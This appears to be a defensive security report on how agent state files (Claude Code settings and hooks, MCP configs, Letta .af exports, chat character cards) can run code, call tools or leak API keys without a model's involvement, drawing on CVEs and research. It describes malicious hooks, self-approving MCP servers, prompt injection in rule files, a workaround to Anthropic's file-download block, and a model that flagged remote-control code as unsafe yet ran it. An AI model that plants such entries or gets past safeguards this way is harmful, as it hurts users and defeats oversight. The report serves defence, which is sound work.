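# Untrusted agent state files: how they run code or call tools without a model, and how to defend against them

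## What an agent state file is and how it can act without a model

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets it use tools and act over several steps. The model only produces text. The program, called the host program, is ordinary software that gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and a server running the Letta agent software are examples. Researchers often call the host program a "harness". *YUL* (2026), a paper on supply-chain security, defines a coding agent as a model plus a harness that runs the model in a loop.

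An agent state file is any file that a host program reads to set up or restore an agent. The host program gets most of the agent's instructions, tools and permissions from these files. People share and download them, and also receive them inside other people's source code. The host program acts on some entries itself, often during startup, without passing them to the model. A command in a file written by a stranger may therefore finish running before any model receives input.

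### Which parts of an agent live in files

The most complete kind of state file is an exported agent, from which another machine can rebuild the whole agent. Letta's *AgentFile (.af)* format, for instance, stores an agent's memory and messages with the source code of its tools. In *lispy.json*, the developer kody-w describes a similar export as a bootable image because the tools stored in it are runnable programs.

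Coding agents spread the same material across many small files, most of them in the repository, the shared folder that holds a project's source code. Instruction files describe the project to the model. Skills are reusable instructions for one kind of task, often with scripts attached. Hooks are commands that the host program runs at fixed points in a session. Other files list servers that offer extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside programs. Permission settings list the commands an agent may run without asking.

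*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public GitHub repositories with an assembled agent setup. Of these, 1,988 contained skills, 1,063 contained MCP configuration and 533 contained hooks or settings files. The sample favours repositories that advertise agent tooling, so these shares are probably lower for software at large.

For each of these parts, it helps to ask whether the user, the model or the harness decides that it runs. Students answer this question in an exercise on a University of Maryland course page about Claude Code. *Beyond source code*, a Google analysis (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026), instead sorts agent-facing files by whether they execute, instruct, connect or extend. Only the files that instruct depend wholly on a model to do harm.

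The terminology is not yet standard. Kapner and colleagues use "harness" to mean the configuration files, not the software that reads them. JACS's *Agent State Schema*, part of a system for signing agent files, classifies memory, skills, plans, configuration and hooks as "agent state", which is close to how this report uses the term. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) uses "persistent carrier" for stored content that can later reach a model or another interpreter with the authority to act.

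### From parsing to the first model call

The sequence below is a composite. Few host programs go through all of it, and the order varies.

1. The host program parses the file, turning its text into data in memory. This ought to be inert, but some parsers rebuild live program objects, and building an object can run code. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025), a security advisory, describes such a flaw in the saved state of LangGraph, a framework for building agents. A crafted payload could run Python code during loading, until version 3.0 of the langgraph-checkpoint package fixed it. OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) records a related weakness in versions up to 4.1.0. *Possible here: running code.*

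2. If the folder is unfamiliar, the host program may show a trust prompt, which asks the user whether to load settings from it. Claude Code and Codex both do this. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) advises developers to treat a yes like running the project's setup script. *Possible here: nothing, if the prompt works as intended.*

3. The host program applies the settings, including environment values that every process it starts will inherit. Claude Code also calls Git, the version-control program, to gather facts about the repository. Datadog Security Labs showed that a project's settings could determine which program actually ran under that name. *Possible here: starting a process.*

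4. The host program connects to the MCP servers in the file. For a local server, the Model Context Protocol specification has the client launch the server as a subprocess. For a remote server, connecting means sending a request over the network. Nobody has to use one of the server's tools first. *Possible here: starting a process or sending a request.*

5. Entries tied to loading or to the start of a session take effect. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists five kinds of action for a hook. Three of them involve no model: running a shell command, sending a web request and calling an MCP tool. GitHub documents a session-start hook for its Copilot command-line agent as well. *Possible here: all three, a process, a request or a tool call.*

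6. The user submits a prompt, and the host program assembles the text for the model. More hooks can fire at this point. If the prompt calls up a skill, Claude Code also runs any shell commands embedded in that skill and pastes their output into the text. *Possible here: again, all three.*

7. The host program sends the text to the model. Even the destination may come from the file: Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra describe two settings files that pointed Claude Code at third-party proxies instead of Anthropic, a change that can hand the proxy's operator the user's prompts and source code. *Possible here: a request to the wrong place.*

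Steps 4 and 5 can happen in either order. At launch, Claude Code fires its session-start hooks before MCP servers are available to them, so it skips any hook that would call an MCP tool. Those hooks run if the session-start event fires again later, for example after the user clears the conversation. A hook that runs a shell command doesn't need to wait for MCP servers.

### The three routes

A state file can bring about an action without a model in three ways. The names below are not standard terms.

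A *trigger* is an entry that makes the host program act when an event occurs, such as a file loading or a session starting. A hook is the coding-agent version of a trigger.

*System-scope code* is code from the file that runs with the rights of the host program or the user's account, outside any sandbox (a restricted environment that limits which files, network addresses and processes code can reach). In Anthropic's documentation, "scope" instead means the range of projects or people a setting applies to.

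A *tool enablement default* is the setting the host program applies to a tool when nobody has specified whether it is on, off or subject to approval. This route is less obvious than the other two because a default usually runs nothing by itself. However, enabling a tool from a local server may start that server's process, and when a trigger calls a tool directly, the default can determine whether the call goes through.

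Defaults are also easy to misread. In Claude Code, a skill's `allowed-tools` field preapproves the listed tools and leaves the others available, though it looks like a list of the only tools the skill may use. Kapner and colleagues point this out, and they found broad entries in the field in 101 of the 2,660 setups. Other host programs may interpret the field differently or not support it. Leaving out an entry can have an equally broad effect, because a Claude Code hook with no filter on its event runs every time that event occurs.

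### An invented example

No real program reads the following file, and its one piece of code prints a greeting.

```yaml
name: garden-diary
instructions: "Help the user keep a gardening diary."
on_load: greet
code:
  greet:
    scope: system
    body: print("Hello from the diary")
tools:
  read_diary: {}
  send_email:
    enabled: false
    change_needs: owner
locks:
  instructions: sha256-EXAMPLE
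```

The `name` line is a label. The `instructions` line is text for the model, so hostile text there would have no effect until a model read and acted on it.

`on_load: greet` makes the host program run the `greet` block as soon as it has parsed the file, before the user types anything or any model receives a request.

The code blocks are listed under `code`, and the only one here is named `greet`. Its `body` holds the program, and `scope: system` lets that program run with the user's rights. This program is a harmless greeting, but any program in its place would run with the same rights, so a reviewer would read `body` before the instructions.

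Under `tools`, the empty braces after `read_diary` mean that the author set nothing for that tool, so what happens depends on the host program. One might leave the tool off, another might ask the user, and a third might switch it on.

`send_email` has a restricted-tool flag, a field that keeps a tool off or requires a person's approval for its use until someone with authority changes the setting. Here, `enabled: false` turns the tool off, and `change_needs: owner` lets only the agent's owner change that. The flag applies only to calls made through the host program's tool list. If `greet` contained its own code for sending mail, the flag wouldn't stop it.

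The entry under `locks` is a lock field, which prevents a value from being changed or ties it to an exact version of its content. It holds a placeholder for a hash, a short value computed from the content that changes when the content does. A host program that enforces the lock would recompute the hash of the instructions and stop if it didn't match the stored one. But the lock covers only the instructions, so someone could rewrite `greet` and the hash would still match. JACS addresses a related weakness, the check-to-use gap, in which someone alters something between its approval and its use. Its signed hook documents always contain the hook's full content, so nobody can swap out a separate script afterwards.

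### Why training a model to refuse does not help

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker's words go into the user's input or the system prompt, from indirect injection, where they are in a web page or document that the model reads. State files can also carry prompt injections. In all eight coding agents the paper studied, an attacker who controlled the project folder could plant text in its rule files, and seven of the eight passed that text to the model without notifying the user.

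In prompt injection, the model reads the injected text and requests a tool call, which the host program checks and runs. Developers train models to prevent this by recognising malicious instructions and declining them. On the other routes, the host program goes straight from the file to the action, so the model has no chance to refuse. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) similarly distinguishes hostile resources that influence an agent's decisions from those that influence what the harness executes.

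Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) reports tests of both versions of one attack. The researchers had found a public skill, Clawsights, that posed as a leaderboard for Claude Code users and uploaded their GitHub access tokens. They redirected the upload to their own domain and ran the skill with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model, which identified the theft and refused. Then they moved the theft into embedded commands of the kind in step 6 and added a line preapproving shell commands. The model again refused to execute the skill, but the commands had already run. Models did not reliably refuse the first version either. In later tests with Opus 4.7, Claude Code ran the skill without noticing the theft.

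In a larger experiment, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*) planted malicious hooks in seven host programs, paired these with five model backends, and made 1,000 runs on synthetic data. The attack had its full effect in 770 runs. Swapping the model hardly changed the success rate for Codex, OpenClaw and Claude Code, with a standard deviation of at most 2.5 percentage points. The rate varied more in the other four, by 4.5 to 9.6 points, because some events fire only when a model uses a tool. The model can therefore affect whether a triggering event happens, but not what the host program does in response. Attacks that needed outside network control or lasting changes to files succeeded least often, which the researchers attributed to network rules, file rules and isolation.

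Li and colleagues also compared the two routes on 50 targets. Hooks that ran the command themselves succeeded 46 times. Hooks that only fed the model a malicious tool description, and left it to call the tool, succeeded 28 times. The paper attributes the difference to the model's place in the chain. This is only partly right, because the hook never started in 12 of the second route's 22 failures, so the model could account for at most ten.

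The same bypass can occur outside configuration files. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial platform for building agents. When they asked its model for code that would give them remote control of the machine, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The platform's debugging page for custom tools ran whatever code a user supplied, without the model checking it first.

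Developers use the hooks that host programs offer to format code after each edit or to block dangerous commands. *YUL* describes the advantage of hooks as deterministic control that does not rely on the model's judgment. That independence makes a hook a sound safeguard if the user wrote it but a problem if somebody else did.

### Who the attacker may be

An attacker who writes a shared file has the easiest position, because they control every line and only need someone to load it. In the Contagious Interview campaign, cited by Datadog Security Labs, fake recruiters persuaded developers to copy and trust a project, and the editor Visual Studio Code then ran a task from it.

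An attacker who contributes to a repository works inside a project that other people already trust, and how much they can do depends on write access. Eykholt and colleagues distinguish someone who can only read the code and post issues, and so must rely on prompt injection, from someone who can change the repository's files. Only the second can add a hook or a server entry directly, though someone without write access gets the same result if a maintainer accepts their proposed change without noticing the entry.

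A compromised dependency can install commands that the agent later runs. Three malicious packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, installed session-start hooks for Claude Code that ran whenever a developer reopened an affected project. A state file may also not specify exactly which code will run. Kapner and colleagues examined 1,063 setups with MCP configuration and found that 260 named a server package without fixing its version, so whoever controls that package's next release may get to choose what runs.

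Malware already on the machine can run code without an agent, but editing a state file lets it start again each time the agent does, possibly with access to the agent's credentials. Advisories tend to rate flaws that need this much access lower. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026), for example, treats the later LangGraph weakness as a matter of defence in depth because an attacker must first be able to alter the stored state. An agent can also be tricked into making the malicious edit itself. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* notes that agents can often write to their own persistent files, including scripts and workflow files. One successful prompt injection could therefore leave behind an entry that the host program later runs without a model.

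## Shared agent files that carry code: Letta's Agent File and chat character cards

People often export agents to share them. Letta, a company whose server software runs agents with long-term memory, keeps a public directory of exported agents that anyone can download or add to. The directory's project page, Letta's *Agent File (.af)*, argues that an owner may spend weeks or months correcting an agent, and that sharing the file passes on the result. Fans of AI role-play similarly swap chat personas in files called character cards. Either kind of download may include code written by someone the user has never met.

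### What a .af file contains

A .af file is text in JSON, a common format for named fields and values. Letta's documentation lists its main parts.

| Part of the file | What it holds | What uses it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The agent's initial instructions | The model |
| Memory blocks | Text about the agent's personality and its user | The model |
| Message history | The whole chat, with a field marking the messages the model still sees | The model |
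| Model configuration | The model's name and context limit | The server |
| Tools | Source code, and a schema describing each tool's inputs | The server or a sandbox runs the code; the model sees the schema |
| Tool rules | The order in which tools run, and limits on their use | The server |
| Environment variables | Configuration values for tools | The tool code |
| MCP servers | Entries for outside tool servers | The server |

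Hostile text in the system prompt, memory or message history can do harm only through prompt injection. Anyone can edit the history in a .af file, so the new owner's model may read a conversation that never took place. This risk is easy to overlook because the history looks like a log.

*Agent File Schema*, a field-by-field reference to an older layout of the format, lists a `source_code` field and a separate description for each tool. The model chooses tools by their descriptions, but the server runs the source code, and nothing guarantees that the two match. A tool described as a weather lookup could also read files, and neither the model nor a person who checks only the descriptions would notice.

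A tool's source code may not include everything that runs, because Letta's current tool definitions can list Python and JavaScript packages that the tool needs, with an optional version for each. If the author leaves out the version, a later release of the package can change what runs, as with the unpinned MCP servers that Kapner and colleagues counted.

Letta sets an agent's secrets to `null` on export. This protects the person sharing the agent but not the person importing it, because an author can add new values to the file afterwards. The model configuration also needs checking because the older schema includes a web address for the model service. A server that accepted this address from a stranger's file would send the user's conversations there.

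Support for MCP servers depends on the version. Letta's documentation includes an `mcp_servers` field, but the project page still lists MCP support as future work. A cautious reviewer would assume that importing the file may trigger a connection to any server it lists.

### What an import creates, and when its code runs

A user can import a .af file through Letta's graphical interface, or a program can upload it to the server. The server then creates the agent. One file may create several agents, because the server returns a list of IDs and the schema has a field for groups.

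At this point the server has the tools' source code but does not need to run it. The code normally first runs when the agent calls the tool, after a user has sent a message and a model has responded. *Letta*, a guide from the sandbox provider E2B, likewise describes Letta sending a tool's code to the sandbox when the agent calls the tool. Letta's importer is therefore safer by design than the coding agents in the previous section, which can run a project's hooks at startup.

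This protection relies on the server treating source code as plain text until then. Letta also processes the code in other ways, such as reading a tool's built-in documentation to work out its inputs. OSV's *CVE-2026-4965* (2026) describes a medium-severity flaw in the file `ast_parsers.py` in Letta 0.16.4, where a function evaluated text as code without making it safe first. An earlier fix, for CVE-2025-6101, was incomplete. A parsing flaw like this might let code run in the server process, even if the owner has set up a sandbox for tools.

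Where a tool runs depends on who hosts the server. Letta's *Tool execution* says that Letta's cloud service runs custom tools in a sandbox. On a server that users host themselves with Docker, which runs software in isolated containers, tools run by default in the same environment as the server. Letta's *Local tool execution* confirms that this environment is the server's own container.

The container keeps a tool away from most of the host machine's files, but not from folders the owner has shared with it. Letta's standard setup command passes the owner's model API key into the container and stores the agent data there, so a malicious tool could look for both.

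In *Self-hosters*, a post on Letta's forum, Cameron warns that running tools without a sandbox can leak API keys, though this is probably not an issue for most people hosting a personal server. That seems right for people who write their own tools, but someone who imports a stranger's agent at home runs the same kind of untrusted code as a business would.

The owner of a Docker server can turn on sandboxing by giving the server an E2B key. Each call to a custom tool then runs in a new sandbox that closes when the call ends, so files from one call aren't available to the next. Sandboxing applies only to tools created from source code. MCP tools still run on their own servers, and Letta's built-in tools run outside E2B.

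Letta's *Sandbox Execution* explains that even in a sandbox, custom tools receive environment variables, which may include secrets, and a ready-made client with full access to the Letta API. A hostile tool may be unable to reach the server's own keys, but it could still misuse the secrets that the agent's new owner gave it, and perhaps change other agents through the client.

Letta no longer maintains the Docker server and recommends newer products. Existing installations keep the old behaviour until their owners switch to one of these, so whether a file is safe to import depends partly on the server's age.

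### Forcing a tool to go first

A .af file can also influence which tool runs. Letta's *Creating Tool Rules* describes `InitToolRule`, which requires the agent to call a particular tool first each time it runs.

The rule's author can set any of the tool's arguments in advance and leave the rest to the model. Letta's API reference, *Run Tool For Agent*, lists an optional `args` field for the rule, whose values override any that the model supplies for the same arguments. Another rule, `ChildToolRule`, limits which tools may follow a given tool and can preset their arguments too. Together, these rules could specify a short sequence of calls and most of their inputs.

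The rule still appears to require a model call. It applies when the agent runs, and the reference describes the preset values as replacing the model's, which implies that the model has already written a tool call. Importing the file would therefore not trigger the rule by itself.

However, the model has much less control than in an ordinary tool call. Suppose an imported agent has a tool for sending notes to a web address, and a rule that presets the address. The model might write a call with a harmless address, and the server would then replace it with the one the file's author preset. A model trained to look for suspicious arguments could miss the attack because it never chose the harmful address. It might still decline to call any tool, and Letta lists a missing tool call among the reasons a run can stop.

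Whether a file can carry preset arguments depends on its version. The older schema stores only a tool name and a type for each rule. The current API includes preset arguments in the agent's saved state, which Letta describes as everything needed to re-create the agent, so current exports probably contain the arguments.

Letta deprecated tool rules in its 2026 announcement *our next phase* to avoid "inhibiting frontier capabilities". The change should eventually remove the forced first call, but some tool rules are protective, including one that requires a person to approve a tool call before it runs. A file that relies on that rule may be less safe on a server that ignores it.

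### Direct calls and the approval default

Letta's API also lets a program run a tool without a model. The program sends the server an agent's ID, the name of one of that agent's tools and the arguments, and the server runs the tool with the agent's state and environment variables. Letta's *Tools* documents a similar request for tools on MCP servers.

A .af file can't send such a request by itself; a program with API access, such as a developer's script, has to send it. An imported tool might also be able to, since Letta gives custom tools an API client. Once a harmless-looking tool runs, its code could perhaps call the agent's other tools directly.

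Approval settings are Letta's main check on what tools do. If a tool's optional `default_requires_approval` field is true, the agent pauses before using the tool and waits for a person to approve or deny the call, as Letta's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) tools* explains. If the field is not set, the tool runs without approval. This is the kind of tool enablement default introduced in the previous section.

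An imported file can probably set this default. The older schema has no field for it, but Letta's current tool definitions have one, and the documentation says .af files contain complete tool definitions. A tool rule in the file can also require approval, at least on servers that still enforce those rules. Either way, whoever writes an untrusted file decides whether its tools initially require approval, and an attacker would leave that requirement out.

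The new owner can require approval for a tool after the import, but has to change the setting on the imported agent itself, ideally before sending it a first message. Changing the tool's default isn't enough, because the default applies only when someone later attaches the tool to an agent, and the imported agent already has its tools.

Approval may not cover direct calls either. Letta describes approval as a pause when an agent tries to use a tool, and a direct request returns only success or an error, with no status for a call awaiting approval. Until a test shows otherwise, it is safer to assume that anyone with API access can run the tool without a person's approval.

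### CVE-2025-51482: a flaw in the server, not the file format

Letta has had a serious flaw in another request for running tools, `/v1/tools/run`. Unlike the request described above, it runs source code supplied by the caller rather than a tool that an agent already has. MITRE's *CVE-2025-51482* (2025), the official record, describes how remote attackers could use it to run any Python code or system command in Letta 0.7.12. Letta meant to confine the supplied code to a sandbox, but a crafted request could escape the restrictions. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting letta package, versions [0,]* (2025) traces the problem to a function that runs tools in a local sandbox.

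OSV's *CVE-2025-51482* (2025) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10, or high severity. Under that rating, an attacker can exploit it without an account on the server, but only if a user takes some action.

The databases differ on which versions are affected and which release has the fix. OSV lists versions up to 0.7.12 as affected and gives no fixed version. Snyk listed every version as affected and reported that Letta had added a fix to its main code but had not yet released it. Mend's *CVE-2025-51482* (2025) lists versions from 0.1.6 up to but not including 0.12.0 as affected and recommends updating to 0.12.0. Because only Mend lists a fixed release, the owner of an older server should update to at least 0.12.0.

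The attack goes through a web request and doesn't rely on a flaw in the .af format, so the attacker doesn't need anyone to import a file, and checking .af files would not prevent it. The fix also doesn't make a stranger's tools safe to run. The case shows that a local sandbox may fail to contain code, which matters to anyone relying on one for imported tools.

### Character cards

A character card describes a persona for a chat program, including its name, personality and opening message. It is often a PNG image with the text stored in its metadata, so the portrait and persona can be shared as one file. The widely used Character Card V2 specification has an `extensions` field, where programs can store any extra data. Card-editing programs must keep entries they don't recognise, so a script meant for one program can pass through several others that ignore it.

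RisuAI, a chat program, uses this field for trigger scripts. Each script has an event, optional conditions and a list of effects. If the event is the user sending a message, the script runs before the model receives the prompt. The effects can change the chat or run code in Lua, a small scripting language.

RisuAI runs this Lua code in an interpreter that can use only the functions the program provides. Some of these functions, including those that query a language model, generate an image or fetch a web address, require a setting called "low level access". The main risks are that a hostile script could spend the user's API credit or put private chat text into a web request, not that it could take control of the computer. The setting is part of the character's data, so a card's author can switch it on, and the user has to decide whether to trust the card.

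SillyTavern, another popular chat program, has its own command language, STscript. Users can save commands as buttons and set some to run automatically, for example when a chat opens. Cards more commonly carry regex scripts, which find and replace text. SillyTavern asks the user before enabling a card's regex scripts. By themselves, these scripts only alter text, but they can make the text on screen differ from what the model receives.

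The community extension JS-Slash-Runner lets SillyTavern cards carry JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. A card that is mostly text on one person's computer may therefore run as a program for someone who has installed the extension.

A card can also run code that its format was not meant to carry. AIRI's advisory for CVE-2025-59053 describes such an attack on version 0.7.2-beta.2 of AIRI, a desktop program for AI companions. AIRI displayed text from a card as part of a web page without sanitizing it, so JavaScript hidden in the text would run. That JavaScript could then call AIRI's function for connecting to MCP servers, which ran any command it received without checking it. A malicious card could therefore run any command on the user's computer when AIRI displayed it, without a model's involvement. Version 0.7.2-beta.3 fixed the problem.

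AIRI's flaw is harder to guard against than RisuAI's scripts. A reviewer can check the field where RisuAI keeps trigger scripts, but in AIRI the dangerous code could be in text that looked like ordinary description, so removing every script field from a card would not have stopped the attack.

### A format without tool code

Oracle's Open Agent Specification, usually called Agent Spec, is a format for moving agents between software frameworks. It stores a tool's name, description, inputs and outputs, but not its source code. If a tool runs inside the host program, the developer loading the file has to supply a function for it. For example, the file can list a tool called `read_diary`, but the developer's own code determines what `read_diary` does.

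This removes the main risk of a .af file, since a stranger can no longer add a Python function to the user's server by sharing an agent. It also stops an author from pairing a harmless description with hostile source code. But the description can still mislead a model, and a developer might connect it to a function that can do more than the agent needs.

Agent Spec files can also cause actions without containing any tool code. A remote tool includes a web address and the contents of a request. An entry for a local MCP server includes its launch command, which could download and run a package. Agent Spec also supports flows, which are fixed sequences of steps, and a step can call a tool without using a model. A reviewer therefore needs to check every command, web address and flow.

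## Claude Code: hooks and tool servers in a project's settings file

People who import a .af file or a character card know they are loading an agent, but people who download a software project may not realize that it can contain settings for a coding agent. In February 2026 the security company Check Point disclosed three flaws in how Claude Code handled such settings. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes how a project could run commands on a developer's computer or steal the developer's API key, the secret that identifies a customer to Anthropic and lets them use its models. Anthropic had fixed all three flaws by the time they were disclosed.

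### Why teams keep settings in the repository

Claude Code reads a project's shared settings from `.claude/settings.json` in the project folder. Anthropic recommends committing this file (saving it in the repository's history) so that everyone who clones (copies) the repository gets the same permissions, hooks and plugins. A team can then set up its code formatter once, and new members don't have to configure anything.

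This also gives control of the settings to anyone who can commit to the repository or get a maintainer to accept a change. An attacker who takes over one employee's account may be able to reach every developer in the company who works on the same code. Donenfeld and Vanunu argue that developers see configuration files as metadata and so rarely review them as strictly as code.

If a setting appears in both the project's shared file and the user's personal file for all projects, Claude Code normally uses the project's value. The user can override it with a local file inside the project, but first has to notice the project's value. Claude Code instead combines hooks from all the files, so a project's hooks run in addition to the user's own.

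### How a session-start hook works

A hook in a settings file has an event, an optional filter called a matcher, and one or more actions called handlers. The `SessionStart` event occurs when a session begins or resumes. Its matcher filters by how the session started. The value `startup` matches a fresh launch, `resume` matches a conversation the user has reopened, and `clear` matches one the user has cleared. When the event occurs and the matcher fits, Claude Code runs the handlers and sends them data about the event.

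Anthropic suggests using these hooks to load recent changes to the code, install dependencies (other software that the project needs) and set environment variables. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* gives the example of supplying the model with a to-do list. Installing dependencies usually means downloading and running software, which is also what an attacker would want a hook to do. A reviewer therefore has to check what a hook downloads and from where, not just whether it downloads something.

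### A trust prompt that did not mention hooks

Donenfeld and Vanunu first tested a session-start hook that opened the calculator app, a common harmless way to show that code has run. They put the hook in a project's settings file and launched Claude Code in that folder. Claude Code showed a prompt to confirm that they trusted the files there, with a note that it might execute files "with your permission". When they chose "Yes, proceed", the calculator opened immediately, without a prompt about the hook, and the session then looked normal.

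The wording was misleading because Claude Code normally shows the user each shell command the model wants to run and lets them approve or refuse it. A user who had seen those prompts could reasonably expect one before a hook ran. Instead, answering yes to the general question about the folder gave permission for every hook in it. The researchers then replaced the calculator with a command that gave them remote control of the machine.

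Anthropic changed the warning in Claude Code version 1.0.87. According to the advisory text in GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), the old warning did not properly explain that accepting would let Claude Code execute files without further confirmation. The advisory has a GitHub identifier but no number in CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws, so anyone searching only by CVE number could miss it.

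This fix told users more about what they were accepting, but a project's hooks still ran once they accepted. That choice can be defended, since a team that shares a hook wants it to run without asking each member every time. But a general warning still leaves users to find out for themselves which commands the project contains. Six months after the fix, the security company Checkmarx made this criticism in *Last Week in AppSec for 26. February 2026* (2026), saying that Claude Code gave some warning but no very clear indication of what it would run.

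### A settings file that approved its own servers

The new warning also mentioned commands in `.mcp.json`, the file where a project lists its MCP servers and the commands that start them. Donenfeld and Vanunu thought the clearer wording would make users much harder to fool, so they looked for a way to run a command without any consent.

They found two settings that approve a project's servers in advance. `enableAllProjectMcpServers` approves all of them, and `enabledMcpjsonServers` approves the ones it names. Anthropic explains that Claude Code writes these settings to the user's local settings file when the user approves servers in a dialog. But Claude Code also accepted them from the shared project file, so whoever wrote the project could approve its servers on the user's behalf.

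For the test, the researchers listed a fake server in `.mcp.json` whose start command opened the calculator, and approved the server in `.claude/settings.json`. When they launched Claude Code, the calculator opened while the trust prompt was still open and unanswered, so refusing would not have stopped the command. As with the hook, they then used the flaw to take control of the machine.

NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes the flaw to a bug in the startup trust dialog and lists version 1.0.111 as the fixed version. From that version on, Claude Code did not start MCP servers until the user gave approval, whatever the project's settings contained.

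According to Anthropic's current documentation, if the user hasn't trusted a folder, Claude Code ignores both settings in the shared project file and lists the servers as pending approval. It still accepts approvals from the user's personal settings, the organisation's managed settings and settings that the user passes at launch, because a repository can't write to any of those.

The local settings file, `.claude/settings.local.json`, was harder to classify because it sits inside the project folder but normally belongs to the user. Git does not usually track it. Before version 2.1.207, Claude Code applied approvals from an untracked local file even in a folder that the user had never trusted. A clone would not contain an untracked file, but a project shared as a zip archive could. Claude Code now waits for the trust prompt before it applies those approvals, except in the user's own configuration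 folder.

### An API key sent before the user answered

Settings files can also define environment variables, such as `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, which sets the address where Claude Code sends its requests to the model. Some organisations change it to route these requests through their own gateway.

Donenfeld and Vanunu studied the traffic by setting the address to a proxy on their own machine, a program that records requests and passes them on. When they launched Claude Code, it sent several requests before they could respond to the trust prompt. These seemed to prepare the session and included file names and recent commit messages from the repository. Every request also carried the researchers' full API key in readable form.

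An attacker could exploit this by committing a settings file with the address of their own server. When a developer cloned the project and started Claude Code, it would send the key to that address. The developer would see only the usual trust prompt, and declining it would not recover the key. The theft worked even if the requests, which were meant for a model, never reached one.

With a stolen key, an attacker can run up charges on the owner's account. The attacker could also reach colleagues' files, because a feature called Workspaces lets several API keys share the same stored files. Anthropic's service blocks downloads of files that users upload, but allows downloads of files that Claude's code execution tool creates. The researchers got around the block by asking Claude to make an identical copy of an uploaded file with that tool. An attacker with one developer's key could also delete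 shared files or add new ones.

NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* lists version 2.0.65 as the fix. Claude Code now makes no API requests until the user has accepted the trust prompt. Updating does not cancel a key that has already leaked, so anyone who opened an untrusted project in an older version should also replace their key.

### Dates and severity

The table combines Check Point's timeline with the versions and scores in the vulnerability databases. The scores use CVSS 4.0, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10.

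| | Misleading hook warning | MCP pre-approval | API redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 | CVE-2025-59536 | CVE-2026-21852 |
| Check Point's report to Anthropic | 21 July 2025 | 3 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Anthropic's fix | 26 August 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 28 December 2025 |
| Publication of the advisory | 29 August 2025 | 3 October 2025 | 21 January 2026 |
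| First fixed version | 1.0.87 | 1.0.111 | 2.0.65 |
| CVSS 4.0 score | 8.7, high | 8.7, high | 5.3, medium |

Two of these dates are uncertain. GitLab dates the hook advisory to 3 September 2025, five days later than Check Point does. Version 2.0.65, which contains the API fix, was probably available before the date in Check Point's timeline, because Nizry reports in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* that Anthropic had patched other flaws in the later version 2.0.71 by 16 December.

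The score for the hook warning comes from Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-37396 · Npm · @Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code* (2025). GitLab gives 8.8, but under the older CVSS 3.1, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Under version 4.0, the hook and MCP flaws received the same rating on every measure, including how much the user has to do. But the MCP flaw was worse in this respect, because its command ran as soon as the user started the program, while the hook ran only after the user accepted a prompt.

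Donenfeld and Vanunu call the flaws critical, but the official scores all fall in lower categories. The gap is widest for the API flaw. MITRE's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026) shows that the flaw's score is based on a low impact on the vulnerable system and none on any other. The score seems too low for a key that opens a team's shared files, though it may be fair for a key with a small spending limit and no shared storage.

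These records show no sign that attackers had used either CVE. In MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked exploitation of the MCP flaw as "none". CISA also marked exploitation of the API flaw as "none", but judged that attackers could automate it. CISA made each assessment on the day its record came out, months or weeks before Check Point published the details, so the assessments can't rule out later attacks.

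### Three ways for consent to fail

The user consented to the hook, but the prompt misled them about what they were accepting. Better wording can fix this if people read it. It would not have protected the API key, because Claude Code sent the key before the user answered the prompt, and the only fix was to delay the request until they had.

In the MCP flaw, Claude Code acted too early and let a file grant its own permissions. It checked for an approval before starting the server, but it accepted one from the same repository that supplied the command. To prevent this, a host program has to check where an approval came from as well as whether one exists.

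Later flaws in Claude Code repeated both mistakes. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) covers CVE-2026-33068, which has a score of 7.7. Claude Code read the permission mode from the project's settings before it decided whether to show the trust prompt. The settings could therefore turn on `bypassPermissions`, a mode that removes most permission checks, and also stop the prompt from appearing. Since version 2.1.257, Anthropic has barred project files from choosing this mode.

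A repository could also imitate a folder that the user already trusted. OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026), which covers CVE-2026-40068 and also has a score of 7.7, reports that Claude Code used a Git file to identify a folder's project without checking the file's contents. A crafted repository could point to a trusted folder, skip the prompt and run its hooks immediately. The attacker had to know or guess that folder's path. Rapid7 lists versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 as affected and 2.1.84 as fixed.

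Nizry, a researcher at the software company Sonar, found other ways for a project to run code before the user answered the prompt. At startup, Claude Code ran the command in the `apiKeyHelper` setting, which fetches an API key, even when the command came from an untrusted project. Certain hooks could also run before the prompt. Anthropic fixed both problems in version 2.0.71, about three months after it had stopped MCP servers from running that early.

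Nizry's other route used Git's configuration rather than Claude Code's settings. Git's configuration is also in the project folder and can name other programs for Git to run, and Claude Code ran `git status` before showing the prompt. Anthropic removed that early command in version 2.0.34, but in version 2.0.50 Nizry found five other Git commands that still ran too early, and ran code through one of them. Instead of removing risky commands one at a time, Nizry recommends that nothing that can execute a command should run until the user approves.

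### What a project can still do after the user accepts

The fixes mostly control what happens before the user answers. Once the user accepts, a project's session-start hooks run without another prompt, as the new warning states. Worms have since spread by writing session-start hooks into projects.

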